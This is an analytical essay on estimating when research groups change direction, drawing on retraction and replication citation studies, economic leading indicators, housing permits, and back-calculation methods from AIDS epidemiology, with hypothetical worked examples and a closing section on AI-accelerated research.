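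The measure would probably miss many changes of direction in alignment research. A group that gives up sparse autoencoders for simpler classifiers may keep citing papers from the same conferences, so its distance would hardly change. The evaluator whom Kao and Reinstein quote also questioned using journals instead of fields.

Hill and colleagues ran a smaller test on psychology findings that failed to replicate, meaning other researchers repeated the study and did not get the same result. A failed replication is more like a negative result in alignment than a retraction is, because the original paper stays in the literature and there may be no suspicion of misconduct. But the smaller sample makes the estimate less precise, and psychologists may hear of a failed replication at a conference well before anyone publishes it.

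*Retractions* (Azoulay, Furman and colleagues, 2014) examined over 1,100 retractions and found that related articles published before the retraction later received 5 to 10 percent fewer citations than carefully chosen controls. The loss was greater when the retracted paper involved fraud or misconduct than when it involved an honest mistake. The 2012 version of *Retractions* also reports that fewer new articles and less funding came into the affected fields. The evidence is consistent with scientists fearing guilt by association, but they may also have learned that the field's foundations were weak. Only the second reason applies after an honest negative result, so the response may be smaller.

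### Why the retraction year is a poor clock

The extra movement began in the year of the retraction, but yearly data cannot distinguish a response within a month from one that took most of a year. If a journal retracts a paper in January and a researcher publishes on a new topic in December, both events are recorded in the same year. The same is true if the new paper appears in January and the retraction follows in December, in which case the retraction cannot have caused the change.

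Projects that continue after a decision make an immediate response to the retraction even less plausible. Björk and Solomon found an average journal delay of about a year between submission and publication. If that delay applies here, researchers had submitted most of the papers published in the year of the retraction before it happened. Those who changed direction in these papers had probably heard of the problem earlier, unless they published unusually fast.

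Researchers often had time to hear of problems with a paper before it was retracted. *Retractions in Rheumatology* found a median of 18 months from publication to retraction, and 31 percent of retractions took more than three years. The median was 13 months for data errors and 18 months for misconduct. In *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, Oppenlaender (2026) compared 46,087 retractions and found that the median delay ranged from weeks to years, depending on the publisher. At one publisher, the computing society ACM, a single incident accounted for 98.3 percent of retractions. When a publisher retracts many papers after one investigation, the retraction date may show when the investigation ended, long after specialists began to doubt the individual papers.

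Suppose specialists learn in mid-2016 that a paper's data are wrong, and the journal retracts the paper in January 2018. A researcher who changes topic in mid-2016, spends nine months on a new project and waits a year for publication will have a new paper out around March 2018. Yearly data would show a response in the retraction year, although the researcher changed topic 18 months before the retraction. An observer should therefore look for earlier warnings, such as a published criticism or an expression of concern, which is a journal's notice that a paper may be unreliable. Oppenlaender counted 2,293 expressions of concern at the same ten publishers.

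Other researchers respond late or not at all. Retracted clinical papers on COVID-19 had more than 1,000 citations, most of them uncritical, according to a preprint described in The Scientist's *Gone but not forgotten*. Many of the citing authors submitted their papers after the retractions, so slow publication can't fully explain the citations. Some presumably hadn't heard of the retractions. Similarly, a paper that uses a discredited alignment method a year later may come from a group that never saw the negative result.

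### The rapid move to COVID-19

Researchers can also move to a new topic quickly. Hill and colleagues found that COVID-19 papers made up 4.5 percent of all new papers by May 2020, only months after the disease became known. For all of 2020, Physics World reports 83,000 COVID-19 papers and 2.63 million others, which puts COVID-19 papers at about 3.1 percent of the total.

This share can't be compared directly with the 2.5 percent response to retractions, which measures how much further people moved. The circumstances also differed, since everyone learned of the pandemic at about the same time and the need for research was obvious. Some institutions gave their staff little choice. Several of the 21 biomedical researchers interviewed for Coburn's *Why researchers change direction* mentioned malaria researchers whose institutions had redeployed them to COVID-19.

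A researcher can enter one topic without leaving another. Someone halfway through a nine-month project could set it aside for a month, write a short COVID-19 paper and then return to it. The new topic would gain a paper almost at once, and the original project would be delayed by only a month. A surge of papers on a new subject therefore shows when researchers took it up, but it's weak evidence that they abandoned their previous work.

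Researchers moved quickly into COVID-19 work, and their papers had more impact than average. But the further they had moved from their earlier work, the less impact their papers had.

### Whether money holds people in place

Hill and colleagues also found that papers far from an author's earlier work acknowledged grants less often. Funders may prefer applicants with a record in the area, which would make money a constraint on changing direction. But researchers may also start before a new grant arrives. At UKRI's 2025–26 median speed, someone who applied in March 2020 would have waited until September for an answer, four months after the COVID-19 share had reached 4.5 percent. Some distant work can also be done cheaply enough not to need a grant. The acknowledgements can't distinguish between these explanations, and they miss researchers who wanted to change direction but couldn't afford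 to, because those researchers published no papers in the new area.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data on targeted funding from the US National Institutes of Health and found that getting a scientist to change direction even slightly takes a substantial amount of money. In an earlier post, *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers warned that lasting changes of direction may cost funders more than they expect. Funding can therefore redirect research, but a small grant may not be enough to get a scientist to switch.

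Researchers don't necessarily leave a topic as soon as a funder turns them down. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared early-career applicants who narrowly missed a grant with those who narrowly won one. It found little evidence that the setback changed the direction of their research over the next ten years, as measured by the overlap between subject keywords in their papers before and after the decision. The keywords were broad medical terms, so they could miss a change of method.

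Coburn found that researchers often changed direction between funding and publication, and that many of those who did had flexible funding. Flexible funding lets researchers start on a new topic while their old grant is still running. Their next grant may then appear months after they moved, so its award date can't be treated as the earliest possible start date for the new work.

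## Deciding which signals move first

Whether a signal leads or lags depends on the event it is compared with. A job advertisement may appear months before a new team's first paper but still lag the decision to set up the team.

House building in the United States follows a similar sequence. A builder decides to build, then gets a permit, breaks ground and finishes the home. Official statistics track the last three steps, which all lag the decision. According to *Housing Starts and Building Permits*, a guide from the home builders' trade association NAHB, nearly half of single-family homes begin construction in the month of the permit and more than 90 percent within two months. For multifamily buildings, about a third begin in the same month and roughly 80 percent within two months. An advertisement's lead probably depends on the kind of laboratory, just as a permit's lead depends on the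 kind of building.

Some builders never use their permits. In 2022, US housing starts were 6.8 percent below permits, according to the Census Bureau's *New Residential Construction Data Relationships between Permits, Starts, and Completions*. Abandoned projects, design changes and misclassified permits explain about half of that gap. Completions were 10.5 percent below starts, almost entirely because the number of homes under construction had grown, not because builders had abandoned them. Comparing two totals from the same year is therefore a poor way to estimate how many early signals lead to later ones.

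The Census Bureau's *Starts Rates* avoids this problem by tracking the homes permitted each month as a separate group and recording what share of them builders start in later months. An observer of research could do the same, for example by listing every job advertisement for a new topic from early 2025 and recording how many of the advertising teams had posted a paper on that topic by the end of 2026.

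### How economists test leading indicators

*Description of Components*, from the business research organisation The Conference Board, lists building permits as a leading indicator of the US economy and the average duration of unemployment as a lagging one. It lists payroll employment as coincident, meaning that it turns at about the same time as the economy. It also explains why each leading series should lead. Working hours, for instance, should lead because employers usually change them before they change the size of their workforce. A laboratory may likewise move staff time to a new topic before it advertises a post.

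Besides a plausible reason for a signal to move first, economists look for evidence in the historical record. Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, scored 122 series from 0 to 100 on six criteria: economic importance, quality of the statistics, match with past business cycles, consistency of timing, smoothness and promptness. They accepted that the weights were partly arbitrary, but explicit scores let others check their judgement.

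Later scores in Zarnowitz's (1992) *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators* confirm that early signals tend to be noisy. On smoothness, 47 leading series averaged 57 points, compared with 87 for coincident series and 85 for lagging ones. Combining series made the signal much smoother, as the 12 components of the leading index averaged 68 points while the index itself scored 100. The components have to measure different things, however, so a workshop paper and its conference version would count as one component.

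Even a combined index can give false alarms. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Increased in November* (2024) reported that the index "no longer signals an impending recession". The last business-cycle peak on NBER's 2025 list is February 2020, so the index's earlier recession warning appears to have been false.

### The signals in order

The table ranks research signals by when they usually appear relative to the project start. "Measured" means data support at least part of a signal's position, and "reasoned" means the position follows from how laboratories and funders work.

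| Signal | Usual position | Coverage | Noise | Can it change without a change in work? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements by those deciding | Before the project starts, but sometimes long after | Low; many groups announce nothing | High | Very easily | Reasoned, with a few known cases |
| Calls for proposals | Months before | Only funders that use open calls | Low | Easily, by rewording topics | Reasoned from funders' timetables |
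| Job advertisements | Weeks or months before | Only groups recruiting publicly | High | Easily, through reposted or unfilled posts | Partly measured: time to fill a post |
| Project starts, seen in code or a filed plan | At the start or soon after | Low; few public code histories begin early enough | Low | With difficulty | Reasoned; coverage measured |
| Grant entries | From before the start to many months after | Only funders with public records | Medium | Easily, through batches and pauses | Reasoned from funders' routines |
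| Preprints | Some months after | About half of ICLR submissions | Medium; they bunch around deadlines | With difficulty, except for labels | Measured relative to conferences; time from start assumed |
| Conference papers | Usually after the preprint | Accepted papers only | Medium; reviewers' decisions vary | Through changes in the conference calendar | Measured from submission onwards |
| Team pages | From before the start to many months after | Only groups that list staff | High | Very easily, through a new website | Reasoned |
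| Citations | Years after, if they respond at all | Most published papers | Low for widely cited papers | Easily, through habit or criticism | Measured in psychology and economics |

Grant entries and team pages are the hardest to place in the order. A researcher with flexible funding may post a preprint before the next grant appears in a database, and a laboratory may list a new team before anyone has joined it. Since most of the upper half of the table is based on reasoning, an observer should check the order against a group's own past changes where possible.

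### Early statements and finished work

Announcing a change of direction takes little effort, and plans can change before anyone acts on them. For example, OpenAI's pledge of computing power for its Superalignment team was evidence of what the company intended to provide, but Leike's later complaint about shortages was better evidence of what the team received. A conference paper is stronger evidence than an announcement that a project went ahead, because someone had to do the work, but it may appear more than a year after the decision.

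An early signal can be steady. Graham describes permits as steadier than starts in *Building Permits Staying Fairly Calm as Housing Starts Whipsaw*, and notes that builders with permits may have to wait for materials, labour or better weather. Applying for a permit also takes effort, which discourages idle applications. By the same reasoning, a call for proposals with a budget is better evidence than a funder's remark that a topic looks promising.

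Waiting for more data makes a noisy signal more reliable but reduces its lead time. Zarnowitz notes this trade-off for moving averages, which smooth an erratic series by averaging its recent values. The same trade-off applies to waiting for a laboratory's third job advertisement on a topic.

How much lateness matters depends on the purpose. Moore and Shiskin thought that a series published five or six months late would do little to help judge whether the economy was turning. A funder deciding this month which topics to support has a similar problem. Someone dating a decision made three years ago can wait for the papers, which are usually more reliable than the original promises.

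### New starts, totals and exits

According to The Conference Board, new claims for unemployment insurance respond more to business conditions than total employment or unemployment does. These totals respond slowly for the same reason a funder's spending trails its new awards.

A research topic might have 100 people working on it, with 20 leaving and 20 others joining each year. If only ten join next year, new entries fall by half, but the total falls by just 10 percent, to 90. An observer counting everyone who works on the topic could easily attribute that drop to chance. Counting researchers' first projects on the topic would reveal the change sooner, provided there were enough of them.

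Exits are harder to see than entries because an entry produces a first paper, while an exit produces only silence. If a group's papers on a topic appear at random times, the chance of seeing none for t months, even though the group is still active, is:

chance of silence = e^(−t ÷ average months between papers)

A group that averages one paper every three months has a 5 percent chance of publishing nothing in a given nine-month period. If it averages one every six months, an observer must wait 18 months for equally strong evidence. An observer watching 20 such active groups for 18 months would still expect one to publish nothing by chance. Conference deadlines bunch papers together, which makes long gaps more common.

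The silence also can't begin until papers from old projects stop appearing. If that takes 13 months after a decision, nine further months of silence bring the total wait to 22 months. A dated statement that a group has stopped is therefore especially valuable, even though statements are otherwise weak evidence.

### Switchers and newcomers

The number of people working on a topic can stay the same while the people change. Suppose 40 researchers publish on a topic in 2025. By 2026, 15 established researchers in that group have stopped, and 12 new doctoral students and three established researchers from other topics have replaced them. The total is still 40, but the topic has lost a net 12 established researchers.

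An established researcher's entry into a topic is evidence of a different decision from a doctoral student's. Established researchers who switch have usually given up some earlier work, so the switch may help to date when they left another topic. A doctoral student has no earlier topic to leave, and may have taken the project because a supervisor had funding for it. Students also learn about a field from papers that describe work done a year or more earlier, so they may keep entering a topic after experienced researchers have begun to leave.

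Publication records can roughly separate switchers from newcomers. An observer might class someone as a switcher if they published at least two papers on other topics in the three years before their first paper on the new topic, and as a newcomer if they had published nothing before that paper. Some people will fit neither description, and the observer should count them separately. A switcher's first paper on the new topic doesn't prove that they have left the old one, so the observer should also track the share of each author's papers on each topic.

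### Changed labels and changed work

A laboratory can rename a team in an afternoon. Researchers can also describe existing work in the language of a new call for proposals, which makes a topic appear to grow even when nobody has started a new experiment.

Housing statistics show how much labels can affect counts. Permit offices often record townhouses as multifamily buildings, while the Census Bureau counts them as single-family houses. In 2022, this reclassification and other changes after the permit added 2.9 percent to single-family starts and cut multifamily starts by 12.4 percent. Some multifamily projects were abandoned or redesigned, but others were only reclassified.

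To tell relabelling from new work, an observer can compare a group's methods, data and code before and after the new term appears. One test is to remove the titles and keywords from the papers and ask a reader to sort them by method. If the reader can't tell the earlier papers from the later ones, the group has probably changed only the label. A term that spreads through papers within weeks of a funding call is also probably a new name for existing work, because new projects take longer to produce results.

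A count based on team names can also miss a change in research. An interpretability team, for example, can replace sparse autoencoders with simple classifiers and keep its name.

### Citations after failed replications

Citations are the slowest signal in the table, because researchers must hear about a problem with a study, change their minds and publish a new paper without citing it. The best evidence comes from psychology and economics, where researchers have repeated many published studies and reported which results held up.

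*Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examined four prominent cases in psychology in which a replication with a sample 23 to 211 times larger than the original study's found no effect. The researchers read 604 articles that cited the original studies, leaving out those from the year of each replication because many were already on their way to publication.

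Favourable citations of a study on whether facial expressions affect emotion fell from 88 to 78 percent of the total after its replication, while unfavourable ones rose from 0 to 7 percent. For an influential study of "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, the favourable share fell only from 79 to 77 percent. In 2019, three years after the replication of the ego depletion study appeared, only 18 percent of the articles that cited the original also cited the replication.

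In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) followed 80 papers from psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, and the gap did not change significantly after the replication results were published. Only 12 percent of the later citations they checked mentioned the failure to replicate.

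Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, analysed 98 articles from 2008 whose replications appeared in 2015. Failed replications reduced citations of the original articles by 5 to 9 percent relative to successful ones, but this difference could have been chance. Fewer than 3 percent of the articles citing the originals also cited the replication. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, examined 95 replications and found little evidence that citations adjusted. The two studies overlap because both draw on the same large replication project in psychology.

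Coupé and Reed (2022), in *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, used different data and a stronger comparison. They started with 204 economics papers, 111 of which had negative replications, and matched as many as they could with unreplicated papers that had similar citation histories. They found no loss of citations from a negative replication. By contrast, they cite estimates that retracted papers lose 65 to 69 percent of their yearly citations, so citations can fall sharply when a journal retracts a paper.

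The main evidence for a decline comes from Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*. They compared citations to 228 papers before and after a failed replication and estimated a 14 percent fall. That figure matches the immediate drop in their model, which also includes a further fall of about 9 percent a year. Together, these would produce a decline of about a third after three years. But they had no comparison group of papers without failed replications, so wider doubts about psychology's methods may explain part of the fall.

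In *From Replication Rates to Replication Evidence*, Holzmeister, Camerer and colleagues (2026) call the evidence mixed and conclude that researchers change their beliefs only to a limited extent. A researcher at Birkbeck, University of London, working with Lukas Wallrich and Lukas Röseler, described a larger analysis in the conference talk *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?* (2026). The analysis uses matched controls and a database of over 1,000 replications.

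In most of these samples, citations alone would not have clearly shown when researchers lost confidence. Citations to sparse autoencoder papers could likewise keep rising after groups stop using the method, because critics cite those papers too.

### Testing a proposed leading signal

The best test of a leading signal uses groups whose decision and project-start dates are known from participants' accounts. It compares them with similar groups that kept their old topic over the same period. The observer should define the signal and set the time limit before looking at the results.

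The invented figures below are for job advertisements that name a new method. An advertisement counts as a warning if it appears in the 12 months before a group starts new work, or in a matching 12-month period for a group that doesn't change.

| | Groups | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed topic | 12 | 8 hits | 4 misses |
| Kept the old topic | 24 | 6 false alarms | 18 |

The signal caught two thirds of the changes and gave false alarms for a quarter of the other groups. In this sample, eight of the 14 warnings (57 percent) were right. But a third of the sample changed topic, which is probably far more than usual. If only one group in ten changes each year, 120 groups would produce eight hits and 27 false alarms, and 23 percent of warnings would be right. An observer could still use advertisements to choose which groups to watch, but an advertisement would be weak evidence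 that a particular group had changed.

The lead itself could also be luck. If two of the four misses were advertisements that appeared after the work had begun, eight of the ten advertisements came first. If each advertisement were equally likely to appear before or after the work began, the chance of eight or more coming first would be 5.5 percent (56 ÷ 1,024). Ten cases are barely enough to show that advertisements tend to lead, and too few to estimate by how much.

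Moore and Shiskin give an example of how much a small sample can mislead. Unemployment among married men appeared to lead downturns by an average of 15 months, but that figure came from only two business-cycle peaks. Longer records of total unemployment suggested a lead of about four months.

Groups that publish accounts of their decisions are probably more open than most, so a test based on them may overstate how often other groups give early warning. Entries and exits also need separate tests, because Zarnowitz found that leads in recent business cycles varied more at peaks than at troughs.

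## Estimating a decision date from counts over time

An observer can learn which groups to watch from a few job advertisements, but needs a longer series of counts to date a change across a whole topic. The observer first corrects the series for growth, deadlines and missing records, next writes down how project starts turn into papers, and then finds the change in starts that best explains the counts.

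The result is an estimate of when project starts changed. For groups leaving a topic, this is close to the decision date, because carry-over adds papers but no new projects. For groups entering a topic, the decision may have come months earlier.

### Correcting the counts

A topic's paper count can rise while its share of the field falls. If a topic had 60 of a field's 1,200 papers one spring and 66 of 1,650 the next, its count rose by 10 percent but its share fell from 5 to 4 percent. Dividing by the field's total output removes the effect of the field's general growth. If the topic makes up much of the field, it is better to divide by the number of papers on all other topics, because a collapse in the topic would also shrink the total.

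The observer can remove the peaks caused by conference deadlines by comparing each month with the same month in earlier years. If May normally brings 1.5 times as many papers as an average month, 30 papers in May are equivalent to 20 in an average month. *Estimating Epidemic Rate Parameters* (2026) uses a similar multiplier for each day of the week, because disease reports vary by weekday. If a conference moves its deadline, the peak moves too, and the observer then has to change the multipliers. A rolling 12-month total would also remove the peaks, but it would spread a sudden fall over a whole year, making it harder to date.

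The last correction is for the recent-data shortfall, the apparent drop at the end of a series when a database is still missing some recent records. The observer divides each recent month's count by the share of a month's records the database normally holds by that stage. For example, three recent months might show 45, 39 and 30 grants, which looks like a fall of a third. If the database normally holds 90, 78 and 60 percent of a month's grants at those ages, the eventual total for each month is about 50. The observer can measure these percentages by saving dated copies of the database and checking how each month's total grows.

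The correction works only if records arrive at a steady pace. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) faced unsteady reporting of AIDS cases in 1989. According to its *HIV Prevalence Estimates and AIDS Case Projections for the United States*, the share of cases reported within three months of diagnosis changed over time, while longer delays were nearly constant. The CDC had reports through September 1989 but used only cases diagnosed by the end of June. An observer of grants can likewise leave out the latest months if the funder publishes irregularly.

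A corrected count is also less certain than a complete one. If the grants are independent of one another, a complete count of 50 has a standard deviation of about √50, or 7.1, while a count of 30 scaled up to 50 has one of about √30 ÷ 0.6, or 9.1. Corrected counts are useful for plotting, but this added uncertainty makes raw counts better for the calculations below. The observer can apply the same corrections to the prediction instead, by predicting 30 entries for a month when 50 are due and the database is 60 percent complete.

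### From starts to papers

The number of papers expected in a month depends on how many projects started in each earlier month and how long projects take:

μ(t) = sum over all months s up to t of x(s) × p(t − s)

Here μ(t) is the expected number of papers in month t, x(s) is the number of projects that start in month s, and p(t − s) is the probability that a project produces its paper t − s months after it starts. The probabilities p form the lag distribution, which the observer estimates from past papers, grants or hires. The formula works for any signal with a known lag, including grant entries and job advertisements.

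Some projects never produce a paper. If a quarter of all projects consistently fail to produce one, the formula predicts a quarter fewer papers every month, and the date of any change stays the same. But if the share that succeed rises from two thirds to three quarters, the number of papers rises by an eighth even if no more projects are started than before.

In a hypothetical example, researchers start 20 projects a month on a topic until month 0, when they learn of a negative result and begin starting only eight a month. Each project produces one paper after a lag of six months (probability 0.25), nine months (0.5) or 12 months (0.25), so the mean lag is nine months.

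In month 6, the papers with a six-month lag come from month 0, when starts had fallen to 8. The rest come from months −3 and −6, when starts were still at 20. The expected number of papers is 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 20 = 17. The last column compares each three-month total with the old level of 60.

| Months | Starts per month | Expected papers per month | Three-month total | Shortfall in standard deviations |
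|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 8 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 8 | 17 | 51 | 1.2 |
| 9 to 11 | 8 | 11 | 33 | 3.5 |
| 12 to 14 | 8 | 8 | 24 | 4.6 |

The number of papers doesn't change for six months. The largest drop, from 17 to 11, comes in month 9, so an observer who dated the change to that month would be nine months late.

Real counts also vary by chance. If papers appear independently of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. For a three-month total of 60, that is about 7.7, so the first dip, from 60 to 51, is about 1.2 standard deviations. Someone watching an unchanged topic for two years, or eight three-month periods, has about a two-in-three chance of seeing a dip at least that large. The next total, 33, is about 3.5 standard deviations below 60 and very unlikely to be due to chance. The change is therefore clear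 only near month 11, almost a year after it happened.

Even that may be optimistic, because the calculation assumes that papers are independent and that the record is long enough to establish 60 as normal. One team may post three papers in the same week, which would make the counts more variable. If the variance is twice the mean, the two dips shrink to 0.8 and 2.5 standard deviations.

### Back-calculation and the AIDS epidemic

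Back-calculation works backwards through this formula. Epidemiologists developed it for AIDS because people could carry HIV for years without symptoms, and in the early years health agencies could count AIDS cases but not new infections. Sun, Nishiura and Xiao (2020), in *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence*, credit the method to Ron Brookmeyer and colleagues and put the median symptom-free stage at 8 to 11 years without treatment. Brookmeyer and colleagues combined the case counts with the distribution of times from infection to AIDS to estimate the past infections that would best account for the cases.

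In research, a project start corresponds to an infection and a paper to an AIDS diagnosis. Epidemiologists have also used the method to date a turning point, which is what an observer of research needs to do. For example, *When Did HIV Incidence Peak in Harare, Zimbabwe?* uses death records to estimate when new infections peaked, because few studies had followed infections directly in sub-Saharan Africa.

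The method is weakest for the most recent period. John Carlin and Andrew Gelman explain why in *Assessing Uncertainty in Backprojection*, a comment on a study by Bacchetti, Segal and Jewell. Very few people develop AIDS within a year or two of infection, so a jump in infections over the latest two years would have little effect on the case counts. In the research example, an observer in month 11 has seen no papers from projects that started in month 6 or later. The observer can tell from the counts that starts fell around month 0, but not whether they have since recovered.

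Estimates for the latest months therefore depend mostly on the assumptions. One analysis in the CDC report implied only about 10,000 new HIV infections among US adults and adolescents from 1986 through 1988. Test results from military personnel indicated many more, and the CDC based its projections on an alternative that assumed 50,000. *Projecting the Number of New AIDS Cases in the U.S.*, by contrast, found that back-calculation and simple extrapolation had both tended to predict too many cases, mainly because new infections had fallen considerably. Like the CDC, an observer of research can look for direct evidence, such as the first commits of projects that have not yet produced papers.

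### Fitting one break

The simplest useful estimate assumes that starts changed once, from a constant level a to a constant level b. The observer tries each possible month for the break, which is written τ, and uses the lag formula to work out the expected papers. The best estimate is the month under which the observed counts are most probable, and statisticians call this the maximum likelihood estimate. For Poisson counts, it is the month that maximises:

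log-likelihood = sum over all months t of [y(t) × ln μ(t) − μ(t)]

Here y(t) is the number of papers observed in month t, and μ(t) is the number expected if the break came in month τ. The formula omits a term that is the same for every τ. Normally a computer also finds the best-fitting values of a and b for each possible break.

Suppose the topic in the example produced these papers:

| Months | Papers in each month | Total |
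|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 22, 18, 19 | 59 |
| 3 to 5 | 23, 17, 21 | 61 |
| 6 to 8 | 18, 15, 19 | 52 |
| 9 to 11 | 12, 9, 13 | 34 |
| 12 to 14 | 7, 10, 8 | 25 |

Treating the levels of 20 and 8 as known keeps the arithmetic short. Month 0 fits best, and the next table shows how far the log-likelihood falls for other months.

| Month of the break in starts | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
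| Log-likelihood below the best | 4.0 | 3.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 4.1 | 4.8 |

The counts are about five times as probable if the break came in month 0 as if it came in month 1, and about 46 times as probable as if it came in month −1. A common rule of thumb for a 95 percent range is to keep every date whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the highest, which here leaves months 0 and 1. Observers usually also have to estimate the two levels of starts, which would widen the range.

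Repeating the calculation with less data shows how slowly the evidence builds. With counts up to month 8, the data are only 1.7 times as probable with a break in month 0 as with no break. With counts up to month 11, they are about 1,400 times as probable.

That comparison is biased toward finding a break, because a search over dozens of months will usually find one where a break fits slightly better than a flat line. To allow for this, the observer can simulate many series with no break, search each in the same way, and count how often chance alone produces an improvement at least as large as the one in the real series. If this happens in one simulation in five, the break in the real series is weak evidence of a decision.

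### Why solving for every month fails

It may seem better to drop the assumption of a single break and solve for the starts in each month separately. In this example, the lag formula rearranges to:

x(s) = 4 × y(s + 6) − 2 × x(s − 3) − x(s − 6)

This gives the exact number of starts if the paper counts equal their expected values. The number of starts in month 0 is 4 × 17 − 2 × 20 − 20, or 8, and every later month also gives 8.

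With the counts in the table, the result is useless. Even if the observer knows that 20 projects started in every month before month 0, the estimated starts for months 0 to 8 are 12, 0, 16, 4, 16, 0, 8, 8 and 16. The true number was 8 in each month. An observer could mistake random variation in the papers for a collapse, a recovery and a second collapse.

The formula magnifies small errors. One extra paper in month 6 raises the estimate for month 0 by 4, lowers the estimate for month 3 by 8, raises month 6 by 12 and lowers month 9 by 16. Since the true number of starts is eight, the estimate for month 9 becomes −8 projects. This happens because variable lags smooth out differences between months. Very different patterns of starts can produce almost the same paper counts, so undoing the smoothing turns small differences in the counts into large differences in the estimated starts.

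Epidemiologists deal with this by restricting the answer, or regularisation. *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) looks for infections that match the reported cases but penalises jagged curves. *Statistical techniques to estimate the SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rate* (2020) rules out negative infections and adds a different penalty, accepting a small bias to reduce random fluctuation. *Dynamics-informed deconvolutional neural networks for super-resolution identification of regime changes* (2022) describes a third method, for influenza deaths, which improves the estimate step by step and stops before it begins to fit the noise.

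Each restriction biases the estimate towards a certain kind of history. A penalty for jagged curves turns a decision taken in one week into a gentle slope lasting months. A penalty on the total size of month-to-month changes is better for abrupt decisions because it allows a few sharp steps between flat stretches. The one-break model is a stricter version of the same idea. Carlin and Gelman also warn that smoothing can make an estimate look too certain where the data contain little information.

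The restricted methods also need data from well before and after the period of interest. To estimate infections from October 2020 to June 2021, *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* used cases from May 2020 to late August 2021. Publication lags are longer, so the observer would need a year or more of paper counts after the suspected decision.

### A sudden or a gradual decision

Paper counts are also poor at showing how quickly a change happened. A gradual alternative to the sudden fall in the example would have 19, 17, 15, 13, 11 and 9 starts in months −3 to 2, and 8 a month from month 3.

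| Months | Expected papers after a sudden fall | Expected papers after a gradual fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 60 | 57.75 |
| 6 to 8 | 51 | 48.75 |
| 9 to 11 | 33 | 35.25 |
| 12 to 14 | 24 | 26.25 |

The totals for the two histories never differ by more than 2.25 papers, while chance alone typically moves them by five to eight. Even with all 12 monthly figures, the difference is only about 1.1 standard deviations. The topic would have to be about seven times as large, with 140 starts a month before the change, for the difference to reach three standard deviations.

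A single break fitted to the gradual case will probably fall near month 0. That is a fair estimate of the middle of the change, but the first researchers started to leave three months earlier. A report should therefore give the fitted month as the centre of a period, unless other evidence shows that the change was abrupt.

A gradual fall across a field can also come from many sudden decisions. If 20 teams each stop abruptly on different days over six months, their combined starts decline smoothly. The fitted break then indicates when the teams typically stopped, and it may not match any one team's decision date.

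### When the assumed lag is wrong

An error in the mean lag moves the estimated date by the same amount. Suppose papers take six, nine or twelve months, with a mean of nine, but the observer thinks they take three, six or nine, with a mean of six. The observer will then date a break in starts to month 3 when it happened in month 0. Both combinations of date and lags predict the same number of papers in every month, so no number of extra papers would reveal the mistake.

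Sun and colleagues report that critics of back-calculation for AIDS objected to its strong dependence on the incubation period, which researchers had to measure in separate groups of patients. An observer of research likewise needs outside evidence of the lag, such as projects whose start dates are known from code or participants' accounts. If that evidence leaves the mean lag uncertain by three months either way, a fitted range of months 0 to 1 for the decision date widens to roughly months −3 to 4. Most of that uncertainty comes from the lag, so collecting more papers would do little to reduce it.

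A change in what counts as a signal can have a similar effect. The official definition of AIDS widened in 1987, and about 15 percent of cases in the latest year did not meet the old one. CDC analysts could restrict their analysis to cases that met the old definition, then divide the result by 0.85 to estimate the total. Similarly, when a topic gets a new name, an observer can track papers that fit a fixed description of the method.

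### Lags that change over time

The formula can allow for lags that change over time if the observer uses a separate set of probabilities for each month in which projects start, so that p depends on s as well as on t − s. These probabilities are hard to estimate because a change in lags can look like a change in the number of projects started.

AIDS researchers had to account for a lengthening lag when treatment began to delay the disease. For the CDC report, Brookmeyer assumed that treatment cut the risk of moving to the next stage by 65 percent, starting in July 1987. The model fitted recent cases well if half of the patients in the later stage of infection and 10 percent of those in the earlier stage had begun treatment that month. Lags can also shorten because people look sooner. Sun and colleagues describe research in England and Wales that found the average time from infection to diagnosis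 fell between 2001 and 2010 as HIV testing expanded. Lags shorten in a similar way when a field's researchers start posting preprints earlier.

AI is speeding up parts of research, at least inside the leading companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often its AI agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may explain only part of the increase.

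These rates can't be converted directly into a shorter lag, because they concern single tasks, whereas a paper requires many, and the gains are uneven. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks involving monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those involving writing code to run and serve models. In its earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), the company expected the hardest tasks to automate to become the main bottlenecks. It also found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what agents wrote, and that people still set research priorities. The time between seeing a negative result and deciding to act on it may therefore have changed little.

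Computing power also limits how much faster projects can go. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to better algorithms. In that model, making labour nine times as fast only triples the rate of improvement. The best outside evidence on the total effect is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on well-defined tasks, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most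 of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also concerns the quality of models, not the time it takes to finish a paper.

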